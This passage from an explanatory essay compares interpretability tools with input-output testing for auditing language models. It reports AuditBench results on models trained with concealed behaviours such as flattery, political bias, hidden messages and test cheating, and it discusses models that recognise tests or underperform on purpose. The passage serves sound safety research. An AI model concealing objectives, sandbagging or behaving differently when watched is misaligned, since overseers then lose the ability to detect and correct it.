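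The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single latent from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit even the training data. One that used about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to lower the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

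The linear probe also reads activations, so this result shows one internal method losing to another that needs less compute, although it is often read as a defeat for looking inside models. However, the probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and people had hoped that the latents would reveal things nobody had labelled.

The latents did help the team find a fault in its dataset, of the sort PAIR's Facets was meant to expose. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with a bracket, so a classifier could have scored well without detecting harm. The team corrected the data. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such faults about as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a reason for the disappointing results. On artificial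 data with known components, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the components, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Researchers have run auditing games to compare how well the two approaches find failures. One group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and others who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the model's concealed objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of the tools from the skill of the people, and a team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer.

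Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained them not to admit it. In each attempt, the agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

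| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts | The model continues plain text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
| User sampling, many prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | The tool fixes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a direction to the activations that should make answers more honest | 22.3% |

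The three best tools examine only inputs and outputs. In each, another language model wrote a varied batch of prompts. When the agent used the same techniques without that help, it did no better than by chatting, partly because it seldom used the techniques well.

Five tools, including sparse autoencoders, read or changed activations. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training in secrecy. On models with the stronger training in secrecy, they did slightly worse than chat alone. On those that had learned from example conversations, no tool of either kind added more than about two percentage points.

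Results varied widely between some behaviours, which the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. The agent identified this once in 16 attempts by chatting, 8 times with the sparse autoencoder and 14 times with a tool that describes activations in plain language. It succeeded 15 times with each of two prompt-writing tools. The comparison favours all the tools, because the researchers had used this model while developing them. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent identify this, but user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work there.

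The agent also failed to use good evidence, just as people saw a jump at age 38 in the census charts and explained it away. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder surfaced latents about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

*AuditBench* is the best available comparison, and it favours testing inputs in bulk. This isn't evidence for visual inspection, because the successful tools have no display and a language model read their output. The researchers say that further work on the tools could probably improve the agent's results, so a better internal tool might change the ranking. They also note that deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to find by reading activations than a fault that emerges gradually in ordinary training.

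### What tested inputs miss

Input-output tests can reveal only behaviour that the tested inputs trigger. If a model passes 10,000 random tests, its failure rate on similar inputs is below about 0.03% by the usual statistical rule, but this bound doesn't apply to other kinds of input. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models hid messages in its output only when it interpreted its task as generating training data for another AI, so a tester who never set up that situation would miss the behaviour.

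A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. More tests of the same sort wouldn't help, since the model would pass them all. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem either. Bau points out that a model's written reasoning is another output, and that training a model to avoid objectionable text can remove objectionable reasoning from what it writes while leaving it in the computation.

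Internal methods can sometimes detect a behavior without inputs that trigger it, because training can leave traces that appear on unrelated inputs. For example, the sparse autoencoder in *AuditBench* pointed to AI regulation when applied to activations from 50 general-purpose prompts. But these methods still depend on the prompts, so they can't reveal a part of the network that no prompt activates.

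### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported activity related to the people's emotions because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and demonstrates it on an untrained BERT model with random weights.

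The researchers ran 300 film reviews through the random network and summarized each layer's activations by their principal components. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive at the usual 0.05 threshold, but the correlations were no longer significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. A harder problem is that a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. A random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, so a classifier can learn which goes with which label even if the network doesn't understand the words.

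The same paper cites studies that found plausible sparse-autoencoder latents and plausible circuits in random networks. A reasonable precaution is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights and report only what the trained one adds. If a probe scores 90% on the trained network and 70% on the random one, training accounts for 20 points of the result. Some of the studies described above include a weaker version of this check. Tigges and colleagues found that a random direction almost never reversed a prediction, which supports their sentiment direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions looked as meaningful as real neurons, which gave them reason to doubt the neurons' patterns.

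Interventions are less likely to mislead than correlations, but their results can be hard to interpret because large networks often have several parts that can each do the same job. If a researcher switches off one head and the answer stays the same, another head may have taken over, so the first could still be important in normal use. And if several circuits are each sufficient for a behaviour, two teams can publish incompatible explanations that both pass their tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions to tell such explanations apart. Input-output methods have the same difficulty, because many mechanisms can produce the same answers on any set of tested inputs.
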